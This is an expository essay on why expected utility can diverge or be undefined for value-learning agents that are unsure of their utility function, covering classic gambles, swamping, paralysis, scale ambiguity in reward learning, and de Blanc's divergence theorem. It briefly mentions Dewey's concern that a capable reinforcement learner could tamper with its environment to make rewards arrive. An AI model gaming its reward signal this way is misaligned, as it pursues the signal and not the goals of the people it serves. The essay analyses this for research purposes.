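# Undefined expected values in agents that are unsure which utility function is right

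## Value learners, expected value and the ways it can fail

A value learner is an agent that does not know which utility function it should maximise. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent gives each candidate function, or value hypothesis, a credence (the probability that it is the right one) and revises the credences as evidence comes in. It then takes the action with the highest average value across all the candidates, weighted by credence. The design is attractive because nobody has to write down in advance exactly what goals a powerful machine should pursue.

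However, the average may not exist. If a candidate utility function has no upper or lower limit, the weighted sum that defines the average can grow past every finite number, or it can contain an infinite gain and an infinite loss with no definite difference between them. The agent then has no ordinary number by which to rank its actions. The first example of this problem dates from 1713, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory, the prevailing account of how to choose under uncertainty.

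### Utility and expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. For an act A,

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates this with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Rain has probability 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 whatever the chance of rain. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

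The ranking of the outcomes is not enough to determine the best choice. If the utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the ranking stays the same. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. The utilities must also represent how far apart the outcomes are, which requires a source of information other than the ranking.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, took it from preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff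 has 5, Bangkok must have 4. Every number on the new scale is four times the old number plus one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that, if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain principles of consistency, some utility function represents that person as maximising its expectation. Any other function u′ that represents the same preferences has the form

u′ = a × u + b, with a greater than zero.

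So preferences determine everything about a utility function except its scale (the constant a) and its zero point (the constant b), much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. With only one utility function, the choice of scale and zero point doesn't change how the options rank. If we multiply the walker's original utilities by 10 and add 3, then 5 and 4 become 53 and 43, and the first option still ranks higher.

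A utility function's arbitrary scale is harmless until the function is added to another one. Two travellers might agree about every lottery between three cities, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. We cannot tell from their preferences between lotteries whose gain is larger. A value learner has to add utility functions together, so it needs an exchange rate between their units, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction does not supply.

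### What a value learner calculates

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) defined value learners as an alternative to reinforcement learners, which maximise the total of a reward signal from their environment. Dewey objected that a reinforcement learner's final goal is the signal itself, so a sufficiently capable one could alter its environment to make rewards arrive whether or not anyone's goals are met.

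Dewey's replacement has two steps. The first swaps the sum of rewards for a utility function defined on interaction histories, meaning the full record of what the agent does and observes over its lifespan. This gives the agent a goal other than reward, but someone has to specify the function in detail beforehand. The second step therefore swaps the single function for a pool of them, with a probability for each. In slightly simplified notation, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

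V(a) = Σ P(h given a) × [ Σ P(U given h) × U(h) ],

where the outer sum runs over every history h that could follow and the inner sum runs over every utility function U in the pool. P(h given a) is the probability of the history, given also everything that has happened so far. P(U given h) is the credence the agent would have in U after living through that history. By choosing this second distribution, the designer decides what counts as evidence about the right goal. Dewey called the choice of pool and distributions "crucial and non-trivial", and the definition puts no limit on how large the values U(h) may be.

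A small case shows the formula at work. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, borrowed it from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch called "Cake or Death". An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives credence 0.5 to the hypothesis that value is the number of cakes and 0.5 to the hypothesis that value is the number of deaths. Acting at once, it gets

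baking: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

killing: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

and so it kills. Now suppose it can first ask which hypothesis is right, that it thinks either answer equally likely, and that it will believe what it hears. If the answer is "cake", it will bake, which is worth 1 by the only hypothesis it still believes. If the answer is "death", it will kill, which is worth 3. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks.

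That last result depends on the inner sum using the credences the agent would hold in each history. Armstrong showed that if a designer uses the agent's present credences instead, the agent judges each answer by a 50–50 mixture, the value of asking falls to 1, and the agent prefers to kill without asking.

This example also shows the missing exchange rate. Suppose the designer measures cake in quarters, so that one cake counts as 4. The cake hypothesis still ranks all outcomes and lotteries as before, but baking at once is now worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1.5 for killing.

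### Bounded and unbounded utility

A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two fixed finite numbers, and unbounded otherwise. Both of Armstrong's hypotheses are unbounded if there is no limit to the number of cakes or deaths, because the thousandth counts as much as the first. A function that assigns n cakes the value 1 − 2⁻ⁿ is bounded, because the value rises with each cake but never reaches 1.

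An unbounded utility function need not assign infinite value to anything. Each number of cakes has a finite value, but there is no upper limit on those values. Expected value can fail only when the sum has infinitely many terms, which can happen in Dewey's formula if there are infinitely many possible outcomes or infinitely many utility functions in the pool. An infinite pool can cause this failure even if each utility function in it is bounded, provided that the bounds grow as fast as the credences shrink.

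The expected value of a single bounded utility function always exists and lies between the function's bounds. If the function is unbounded, whether the expected value exists depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the values rise.

### Sums that converge absolutely

Suppose an action leads to n cakes with probability 2⁻ⁿ: one cake with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on without end. If value is the number of cakes, the expected value is

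1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2.

The possible values have no limit, but the probabilities shrink so much faster that the total is only 2. A sum like this converges absolutely, which means that it would still be finite if every negative term were made positive. Its total is the same whatever order the terms are added in. An agent with an unbounded utility function can compare such options in the ordinary way.

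### Sums that diverge to infinity

The classic failure is the St Petersburg gamble, which descends from a problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in a letter of 1713. Its name comes from the St Petersburg journal in which his cousin Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ units of utility. The probability of this is 2⁻ⁿ, so the expectation is

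1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which exceeds every finite number. If the organisers call the game off after ten tosses without heads, it is worth 10 units, and if they call it off after a million it is worth a million. Yet the player of the full game wins no more than 4 units three times out of four. The expectation is also useless for telling such gambles apart: add one unit to every prize, and it is infinite as before.

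The early versions offered prizes in money, so their expected utility could be finite if utility grew slowly enough with money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* relates, the mathematician Cramér suggested in 1728 that the value of money might grow only as its square root. In his version the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, and the expected utility is about 1.71, the utility of a certain 2.9 coins. The square root has no upper bound, but it grows too slowly to offset the falling probabilities of these particular prizes. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that if the prizes are raised until their utilities double at every toss, the expected utility is infinite again. Some schedule of prizes has this effect for any utility function with no upper bound, which is why the modern gamble states its prizes directly in utility.

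The existence of such a gamble does not mean that an agent will face it. If the prizes stay at 2ⁿ units but the coin lands heads with a probability p greater than one half, the expectation is finite and equal to 2p / (2p − 1). The gamble is worth 4 units at p = 2/3, 51 units at p = 0.51 and 501 units at p = 0.501, and its value is infinite at p = 1/2. An unbounded utility function has a finite expectation whenever large values are improbable enough, but an agent whose credences are very slightly off may mistake an infinite expectation for a finite one, or the reverse.

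### Infinity minus infinity

When a gamble's expected value diverges to plus infinity, the agent can still rank it above any finite prize. If losses are also unbounded, the agent may not be able to do even that. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives a St Petersburg prize or has to pay one. A gain of 2ⁿ and a loss of 2ⁿ each have probability 2⁻ⁿ/2, so every possible gain contributes +1/2 to the sum and every possible loss contributes −1/2. The gains add up to infinity and the losses to minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

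The gamble's expectation is undefined because the total depends on the order in which its terms are added. Pairing each gain with the matching loss gives a total of zero. Taking two gains for each loss gives groups of +1/2, which add up to infinity. The second ordering still includes every term, because there are infinitely many gains and losses.

A value learner's expected value can also be undefined because its hypotheses disagree. Suppose that an action leads to outcome n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, that one hypothesis values outcome n at 2ⁿ and another at −2ⁿ, and that the agent gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5 whatever the outcome. Dewey's formula averages over the hypotheses within each outcome first, so the two values cancel and the total is zero. If the agent instead calculates the expectation under each hypothesis before averaging, it gets half of infinity minus half of infinity,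 which is undefined. With finitely many terms the two procedures always agree, so a designer would normally have no reason to care which one the program uses.

### Sums that depend on the order of the terms

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing Expectations*, described a gamble whose expectation seems to exist until one looks closely. In their Pasadena gamble, someone again tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n and n is odd, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units. If n is even, the player loses 2ⁿ/n units. Multiplying by the probabilities and adding in the order of the tosses gives

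1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2,

or about 0.69. Now add exactly the same terms, but take two negative ones after each positive one:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Subtracting 1/2 from 1, 1/6 from 1/3, 1/10 from 1/5 and so on leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is the original series with every term halved, so the total is half of ln 2.

Reordering the terms can produce any total, because the positive terms alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) grow past every number, and so do the negative ones in the other direction. To reach 1.5, we add positive terms until the total passes 1.5, which takes three of them. We then subtract 1/2, leaving about 1.03, add positive terms until the total passes 1.5 again, subtract 1/4, and continue. The overshoots shrink as the terms do, so the total converges to 1.5. Riemann proved that this works for any target, including plus and minus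 infinity, whenever a series converges only conditionally, meaning that it converges in some order but would diverge if all its terms were made positive.

Formally, the Pasadena gamble has an undefined expectation, just like the coin toss between winning and paying a St Petersburg prize. But its terms shrink towards zero, unlike those of the coin toss, so adding them in one particular order gives a finite number.

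Nover and Hájek argue that the agent cannot justify a value of ln 2 by insisting on summing the gamble's terms in the order of the tosses. They imagine the terms written on a stack of cards, one for each possible outcome, which somebody drops and picks up in a different order. The gamble is the same, they argue, so its value cannot depend on the order of the cards. Kenny Easwaran later defended ln 2 on other grounds, as the gamble's weak expectation, which is the number to which the average payoff of many independent plays converges in probability. The standard theory does not provide this value, and it also cannot explain why the Altadena game, which pays one unit more in every case, is better than the original gamble.

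The appeal to a natural order is even weaker for a value learner than for coin tosses, which happen one after another. The possible histories of the world and the utility functions in a pool have no order except the one in which a program lists them. Two programs with the same credences and value hypotheses could list them differently and choose different actions.

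## How one unbounded hypothesis affects the whole calculation

A value learner can be almost certain that the right utility function is bounded and still be unable to use its expected values. Suppose that an agent bakes cakes and gives a credence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ to a bounded hypothesis, under which n cakes are worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. It gives the remaining credence of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, to an unbounded hypothesis, under which n cakes are worth n. The value of an action is then

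V = (1 − 10⁻⁹) × (its expected value under the bounded hypothesis) + 10⁻⁹ × (its expected value under the unbounded one).

The first term never exceeds 1, but the second is unbounded, and if it is infinite then so is V. The effect on the agent's choices depends on how many of its actions have an infinite second term.

### Swamping

Suppose the agent can either bake ten cakes itself or send its flour to a factory. With a probability of one in a million, the factory delivers a St Petersburg number of cakes, meaning 2ⁿ cakes with probability 2⁻ⁿ for each positive integer n. Otherwise it delivers nothing.

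| Action | Bounded hypothesis | Unbounded hypothesis | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake ten cakes | 0.999 | 10 | 0.999 |
| Use the factory | 0.00000086 | infinite | infinite |

The agent uses the factory even though it is almost certain of a hypothesis on which the factory is nearly worthless. This is called swamping, where a value hypothesis with a tiny credence determines the choice because its stakes are so large. Cutting that credence from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ makes no difference, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite.

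Swamping can also happen with finite values. Suppose the factory has a one-in-a-million chance of delivering N cakes. With a credence of 10⁻⁹, the unbounded hypothesis adds 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × N to the factory's expected value, which outweighs the ten certain cakes once N reaches about 10¹⁵. The size of the credence matters here, unlike in the infinite case, since a credence of 10⁻¹² would raise the required N to about 10¹⁸. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls this finite fanaticism and treats infinite values as a worse form of the same problem.

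### Paralysis

The agent in the table can at least rank its two actions. It could not do so if baking at home might also lead to the gamble, perhaps because the factory's owner could one day take over the oven. If the agent gives this a probability of 10⁻³⁰, both actions have infinite expected value, so V no longer ranks one above the other and the agent is paralyzed.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) found this flaw in the most famous argument from infinite value. Pascal argued that if God's existence has any positive probability, the infinite reward of salvation outweighs any finite loss, so a rational person should "wager for God" by living in a way that fosters belief. Hájek considered someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering outright. So does a plan to wager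 only if a die lands six, or only if a lottery ticket wins. Even someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer should assign some probability to ending up a believer. Every action therefore has the same infinite expected utility, and "all practical reasoning turns out to be useless". Hájek concluded that decision theory cannot use infinite utilities of this simple kind.

Bradley Monton replied in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* that an agent should recalculate its expected utilities when it gets new evidence. If the coin lands tails, the agent need not stick to its earlier plan, which now offers only a finite amount. This deals with the coin toss, but it doesn't help if the plan still has some chance of the infinite reward after tails, as Hájek thinks every course of action does.

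A paralysed value learner also has no reason to investigate. The agent in Armstrong's "Cake or Death" example asked which hypothesis was right because asking had a higher expected value than acting at once. If asking, baking and doing nothing all have infinite expected value, the agent loses that reason to ask.

One possible repair is George Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule, which says that when several actions offer the infinite prize, an agent should choose the one most likely to obtain it. The baking agent would then choose the factory, because one in a million is more than 10⁻³⁰. The rule lets the agent act again, but the unbounded hypothesis alone determines its choice.

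### Opposite signs and the order of averaging

The agent might also give some credence to a reversed hypothesis, under which cakes are harmful and n cakes are worth −n. The factory's expected value is plus infinity under the unbounded hypothesis and minus infinity under the reversed one. If each of these has a credence of 10⁻⁹ and the bounded hypothesis has the rest, the credence-weighted average of the three expected values is undefined. If every action has some chance of leading to the gamble, every action has an undefined expected value.

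This assumes that the agent calculates the expected value under each hypothesis before averaging across hypotheses. Dewey's formula averages across hypotheses within each outcome first, so the two small hypotheses cancel. That leaves only the bounded hypothesis, so the agent bakes ten cakes.

However, the cancellation works only if the two credences are equal. If the reversed hypothesis has a credence of 0.9 × 10⁻⁹, each outcome keeps a surplus of 10⁻¹⁰ × n, and the factory is worth plus infinity. If its credence is slightly above 10⁻⁹, the factory is worth minus infinity. In either case, averaging by outcome has only replaced an undefined value with swamping.

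The match must also hold in nearly every outcome, because Dewey's formula uses the credences that the agent would have after each history. Write uₙ and rₙ for its credences in the unbounded and reversed hypotheses after a delivery of 2ⁿ cakes. Leaving aside the factory's one-in-a-million chance of working, that outcome contributes

2⁻ⁿ × (uₙ × 2ⁿ − rₙ × 2ⁿ) = uₙ − rₙ,

so the total is the sum of the differences between the two credences. If the differences shrink like 2⁻ⁿ, the total is finite. If they shrink only like 1/n, it is infinite. If they shrink like 1/n and alternate in sign, the agent has the series from the Pasadena gamble, whose total depends on the order of the terms.

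The two ways of averaging give the same result if the double sum converges absolutely. They also give the same result if no term is negative, though that result may be infinite.

When infinite gains and infinite losses are both possible, an agent might try to maximise the probability of an infinite gain minus the probability of an infinite loss. Baker objects that this rule ignores everything finite. Suppose one option almost certainly brings enormous suffering, with a tiny chance of an infinite gain and an even tinier chance of an infinite loss. Another option is certain to bring an astronomical but finite amount of good. An agent following the rule would choose the first option, because its chance of an infinite gain is greater than its chance of an infinite loss.

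### Bounded hypotheses that diverge together

Removing every unbounded hypothesis does not solve the problem. An amplification of a value hypothesis ranks everything as the original does but multiplies all its values by a constant. Suppose the baking agent keeps its credence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ in the bounded hypothesis and spreads the other 10⁻⁹ over amplifications of it, with a credence of 10⁻⁹ × 2⁻ⁿ for the one that multiplies values by 2ⁿ. Each amplification is bounded, since its values stay below 2ⁿ. One cake is worth 1/2 on the original scale, so together the amplifications add

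10⁻⁹ × (2⁻¹ × 2¹ × 1/2 + 2⁻² × 2² × 1/2 + …) = 10⁻⁹ × (1/2 + 1/2 + …),

which is infinite. Ten cakes are also worth infinity. The agent cannot choose between one certain cake and ten, even though every hypothesis in its pool ranks ten above one.

The result also depends on where zero is set. Subtracting 0.9 from every original value doesn't change the rankings, but after amplification, three or fewer cakes are worth minus infinity and four or more are worth plus infinity.

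The sum can diverge even if the multipliers don't grow exponentially. If the credence in a multiplier k is proportional to 1/k², each multiplier adds an amount proportional to 1/k, and the sum diverges. The sum converges if the credence is proportional to 1/k³ instead. For the sum to converge, an agent's credences must therefore fall quickly enough along an infinite list of hypotheses, even though those hypotheses agree about every choice.

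MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that amplifications of a theory are separate hypotheses, though one might deny this. They hold that moral theories can share a single scale of value, so multiplying a theory's values by any constant gives a distinct theory. They would divide credence among these versions using ordinary ethical methods, such as intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. For example, someone who used to favour relatives and comes to think that everyone might count equally has no reason to adopt a version on which strangers matter a million times more than before. This is a reason for low credence in extreme amplifications, but it does not establish how fast credences fall as the multipliers grow.

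An unknown discount factor can produce the same divergence. Many learning agents multiply a reward that arrives t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Suppose the agent does not know the right discount factor and spreads its credence uniformly between 0 and 1. The total is finite for every possible γ, but its expectation is the integral of 1/(1 − γ) from 0 to 1, which is infinite. Values of γ up to 0.99 contribute about 4.6, values up to 0.9999 about 9.2, and every further nine adds another 2.3. The same result appears one step at a time: the average of γᵗ over the uniform distribution is 1/(t + 1), so the expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit.

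A reward of 2 at every step also has an infinite expected total, so the agent cannot rank it above a reward of 1. If the designer had chosen a credence density of 2(1 − γ), which falls to zero as γ approaches 1, the expected total would have been 2 for a reward of 1 and 4 for a reward of 2.

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, gives an example in which the agent is uncertain about a fact. Suppose the world faces a constant hazard rate h, meaning a fixed chance per year of coming to an end. Its expected duration is then 1/h years, which is finite for every positive h. But if h is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum K, the expected duration is

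(1/K) × ∫ (1/h) dh, taken from 0 to K,

which is infinite. The cause is the small credence in very low hazard rates, which accounts for nearly all the probability of a very long future. With a known hazard of 1% a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is below 10⁻⁴³. With a hazard spread uniformly between 0 and 1%, it is about 1%, and even the chance of lasting a million years is about 0.01%.

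A bounded utility function is unaffected by this because it limits the value of a long future. But suppose the baking agent's unbounded hypothesis counts years of good life instead of cakes. Under that hypothesis, nearly every ordinary action has infinite expected value because it leaves the hazard rate unknown. Even without a factory or gamble, a credence of 10⁻⁹ in the hypothesis is enough to prevent the agent from ranking these actions by expected value.

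### Why evidence may not help

Revising its credences may not free a value learner from these problems, partly because evidence usually makes a hypothesis less likely without refuting it completely. If the baking agent sees evidence that favours the bounded hypothesis by a billion to one, its credence in the unbounded one drops from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻¹⁸, but an expected value that was infinite before the update is still infinite.

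Some evidence does not even reduce the credences that make the expectation infinite. In the hazard-rate example, learning that the world has survived for t years multiplies the credence in each rate h by a factor proportional to e^(−ht). This factor is largest for the lowest rates, so the expected remaining duration stays infinite no matter how long the world has lasted.

Choices among ordinary outcomes cannot reveal how utility behaves at extreme ones. The agent's two original hypotheses are easy to tell apart by offering someone either one cake for certain or an even chance of three cakes or none. The certain cake is better under the bounded hypothesis, with an expected utility of 0.5 against 0.4375, and the gamble is better under the unbounded one, with 1.5 against 1. But a different unbounded function could agree with the bounded one up to a thousand cakes and then add a full unit for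 every further cake. No choice between lotteries of up to a thousand cakes distinguishes these two functions. Any finite set of choices involving finitely many outcomes has a largest outcome, and both bounded and unbounded functions can share the same values up to that point. Such choices therefore leave the agent's relative credence in the two functions where the designer set it.

Amplifications are even harder to detect, because they agree about every outcome. Reward learning infers a reward function from human behaviour or judgements. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that even unlimited data on preferences between lotteries do not determine the scale of the reward function. Unlimited comparisons between sequences of behaviour do not determine it either, if the people making them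 never make mistakes.

Better experiments do not remove this ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an experimenter who can put an agent into any environment with a given set of states and actions. A few experiments are enough to recover the agent's reward function as fully as theory allows, but multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what the agent does. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, like the difference between counting in dollars and in cents. That is reasonable for describing or predicting one agent, but when a value learner adds several utility functions, their units affect which action has the highest total.

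Mistakes can reveal more than perfect choices. In a common model, Boltzmann noise, a person chooses the better of two options with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the difference in value and β measures how reliably the person chooses. The person makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, so the error rate carries information about Δ. Skalse and colleagues showed that unlimited data of this kind can determine the scale if β is known. This could even repair the divergent sum of amplifications. If the original hypothesis has βΔ = 1, it predicts the better choice about 73% of the time, while the amplification by 2ⁿ predicts a mistake with probability of only about e^(−2ⁿ). After one observed mistake, credences in the large amplifications fall so steeply that the sum converges.

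But this repair depends on knowing β. The same 73% fits a difference of 1 with β = 1 or a difference of 1,000 with β = 0.001. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows that in competitive games, if the players' rationality is unknown, scaling the rewards and the noise together explains their behaviour equally well. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer travellers' preferences from their routes, notes the same equivalence. An agent that allows for unknown β can therefore keep all its amplifications by assuming a noisier person for each one. Skalse and colleagues also caution that many other kinds of noise do not reveal the scale.

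*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a more favourable result. It shows that an observer can recover a reward function up to an added constant from behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. The model includes a bonus for randomness in the agent's behaviour, and the weight on that bonus sets the unit of measurement, so the result fixes the reward's scale only if the observer knows the weight.

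Data can also fail to reveal the discount factor, γ. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers people who compare short pieces of behaviour by their total reward. It shows that comparisons between pieces only one step long carry no information about γ, because discounting has no effect within a single step. An agent that started with a uniform distribution over γ would still have it after any number of such comparisons, and its expected total would still be infinite.

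### The dispute over importing a remedy

Moral philosophers have found the same problem in the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of a moral theory's reasons for choosing an option. The rule multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds the results and recommends the option with the highest total. Each theory scores the whole option before the rule averages the scores, so infinite gains and losses cannot cancel outcome by outcome.

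MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule, but they illustrate its difficulty with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. Doug has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is 9.99 units better than not lying, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If lying has a value of minus infinity on the absolutist theory, Doug should not lie under the rule. MacAskill and colleagues find this absurd, but they point out that the true situation is worse. Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong not to save the lives, and for every option he should have some credence that it is infinitely right and some that it is infinitely wrong. They admit that this "simply breaks" the rule, because the total for every option is then undefined.

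They reject the suggestion that Doug give such theories zero credence. On the standard understanding, zero credence means that no evidence could change his mind, and they can easily imagine relevant evidence, such as all of his intellectual peers coming to accept absolutism after long reflection. Their main reply is that the problem also arises outside morality. Someone who is certain about ethics may still give some credence to an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. They expect the best solution for uncertainty about facts to be the best one for uncertainty about morality too, although they add that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one.

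They also suggest that Doug could compare the theories by assuming that lying is equally bad under both, rather than that saving a life is equally good under both. Saving a life would then have only infinitesimal value under absolutism. Suppose Doug divides his credence in utilitarianism between two versions, one for each comparison. Under the rule, he should then lie if the second version has at least 1/99 as much credence as absolutism. That is the intuitive answer, but the version of utilitarianism with most of his credence can now only break ties.

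Baker doubts that remedies from ordinary decision theory will transfer to moral uncertainty. The most common remedy is to require that utility be bounded, which may be acceptable when the utility function represents an agent's own preferences. But moral theories have their own value functions, and some are unbounded. Under a theory in which every additional happy person adds the same amount of value, for example, total value has no upper limit. Proposing a bounded version of this theory just gives the agent another theory to consider, and any positive credence in the original brings the problem back.

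An agent could instead leave the theories unchanged and pursue the values they assign more cautiously, for example by putting all choiceworthiness scores through a bounded function before averaging them. Baker considers this a plausible response, but argues that it obscures large differences in stakes near the bound. The agent should also be unsure whether so much caution is correct. If it gives some credence to the original rule, one option may still be infinitely better according to that rule, and the agent needs a reason to disregard this. Another proposal reduces the weight of small probabilities. If the reduced weight is still positive, a theory with high enough stakes can outweigh the rest. Reducing the weight to zero raises separate objections.

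According to knowledge-first decision theory, people may ignore possibilities that they know to be false, even if their credence in them is not quite zero. We plausibly know that a mugger who claims godlike powers is lying. Baker replies that we do not know that absolutism is false, or that every extreme amplification of every moral theory is false. An amplification gives the same verdicts as the original for the same reasons and is about equally simple, so we have only raw intuition to tell them apart. Baker adds that if a theory becomes fanatical when multiplied by k, someone who rejects the k-fold version could easily have made the same judgement about a version just below the threshold, so that judgement is too unreliable to count as knowledge. This second argument applies only near the threshold, and the amplifications that make a sum diverge lie far beyond it, so Baker's reply depends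 mainly on the first.

Baker also finds that using infinite numbers with finer distinctions prevents paralysis but not swamping, and that rescaling the theories prevents swamping only by ignoring real differences in stakes. Baker concludes that the rule looks less plausible than rivals that do not average, such as following the theory in which one has the most credence.

Unlike Doug, the designer of a value learner can choose the pool of hypotheses. Leaving out all unbounded functions and all very large amplifications keeps every expected value finite. But MacAskill and colleagues' objection to zero credences then applies, because if an excluded function is the right one, the agent can never learn this.

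## Why broad priors over possible worlds make expected value diverge

An agent with an unbounded utility function can have infinite expected values because of one particular belief, such as a small chance of a St Petersburg gamble or uncertainty about a hazard rate. A broad prior can also make expected values diverge, without any such belief. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that if an agent gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and its utility function is computable and unbounded, then the expected utility of every untried action fails to converge.

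### The universal prior

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. Evidence cannot raise a probability of zero, so an agent that may have to cope with any world needs a prior that rules out as few worlds as possible.

Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964. It covers every computable environment, meaning every world whose behaviour a computer program could generate, and gives simpler worlds more weight. A world's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the world's weight is 2^(−K). A world with K = 20 has a weight of about one in a million, and each further bit halves the weight.

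The best-known agent with this prior is AIXI, a theoretical model that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI maximises its expected total reward over all computable environments, using Solomonoff's weights. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is an upper limit on how well any agent could do across all these environments.

AIXI's expected values always exist. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) sets out the standard definition, in which every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is fixed below 1, so the total discounted reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). A value learner's expected values are not guaranteed to exist if any of the utility functions it considers is unbounded.

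### Why the sum cannot converge

De Blanc's 2007 theorem concerns a single choice. Imagine a machine with numbered buttons, each of which delivers some number of cakes. The agent has already pressed a few buttons and is considering button k, which it has not tried. A hypothesis about the machine is a function f that gives the number of cakes for every button, so the expected utility of pressing k is

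EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k)), summed over all hypotheses f.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Given a program for any such function, a computer can calculate a positive lower bound on the function's probability. The probability itself need not be computable.
- The utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value never falls below that of some unbounded function that a computer can calculate.

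Solomonoff's prior satisfies the second assumption. If a program of L bits generates a world, the shortest such program has at most L bits, so the world's weight is at least 2^(−L). The third assumption holds if utility is the number of cakes.

The sum fails to converge because short programs can produce enormous numbers. The notation 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 3³, which is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers with that many 3s in it. If a program that delivers 3↑↑↑3 cakes takes 1,000 bits, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, but the product of 3↑↑↑3 and 10⁻³⁰¹ is still enormous. Adding another arrow takes only a few more bits and makes the number vastly larger.

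To turn this into a proof, de Blanc numbers all programs and defines B(x) as the largest output, on input k, of any program numbered up to x that halts. This resembles the busy beaver numbers, which measure how much programs of a given size can do before they halt. No computable function stays above B. Suppose that a computable function F did. By the recursion theorem, programs can use their own numbers, so some program, numbered m, outputs F(m). Then B(m) is at least F(m), which contradicts the assumption. Nor can a computable function stay above B with only finitely many exceptions, because adding a constant to it would remove the exceptions. So B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

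The next step turns large outputs into hypotheses about the machine. For each program n, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that repeats the known results for the buttons already pressed. For any other button, it runs program n and delivers enough cakes to make the utility at least as large as n's output. Writing this hypothesis as a program requires only program n and some fixed extra code, so a computer can calculate a lower bound on its probability. Let 1/q(x) be the smallest of these lower bounds among the first x programs. Then q is computable, so B(x) is at least q(x) for infinitely many x. Whenever this happens, the program with the largest output gives a hypothesis that contributes at least

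(1/q(x)) × B(x) ≥ 1

to the expected utility, in absolute value. The sum therefore contains infinitely many terms of size 1 or more.

These terms do not shrink to zero, unlike those of the Pasadena gamble, so they have no finite sum in any order. If utility is never negative, every untried button has infinite expected utility.

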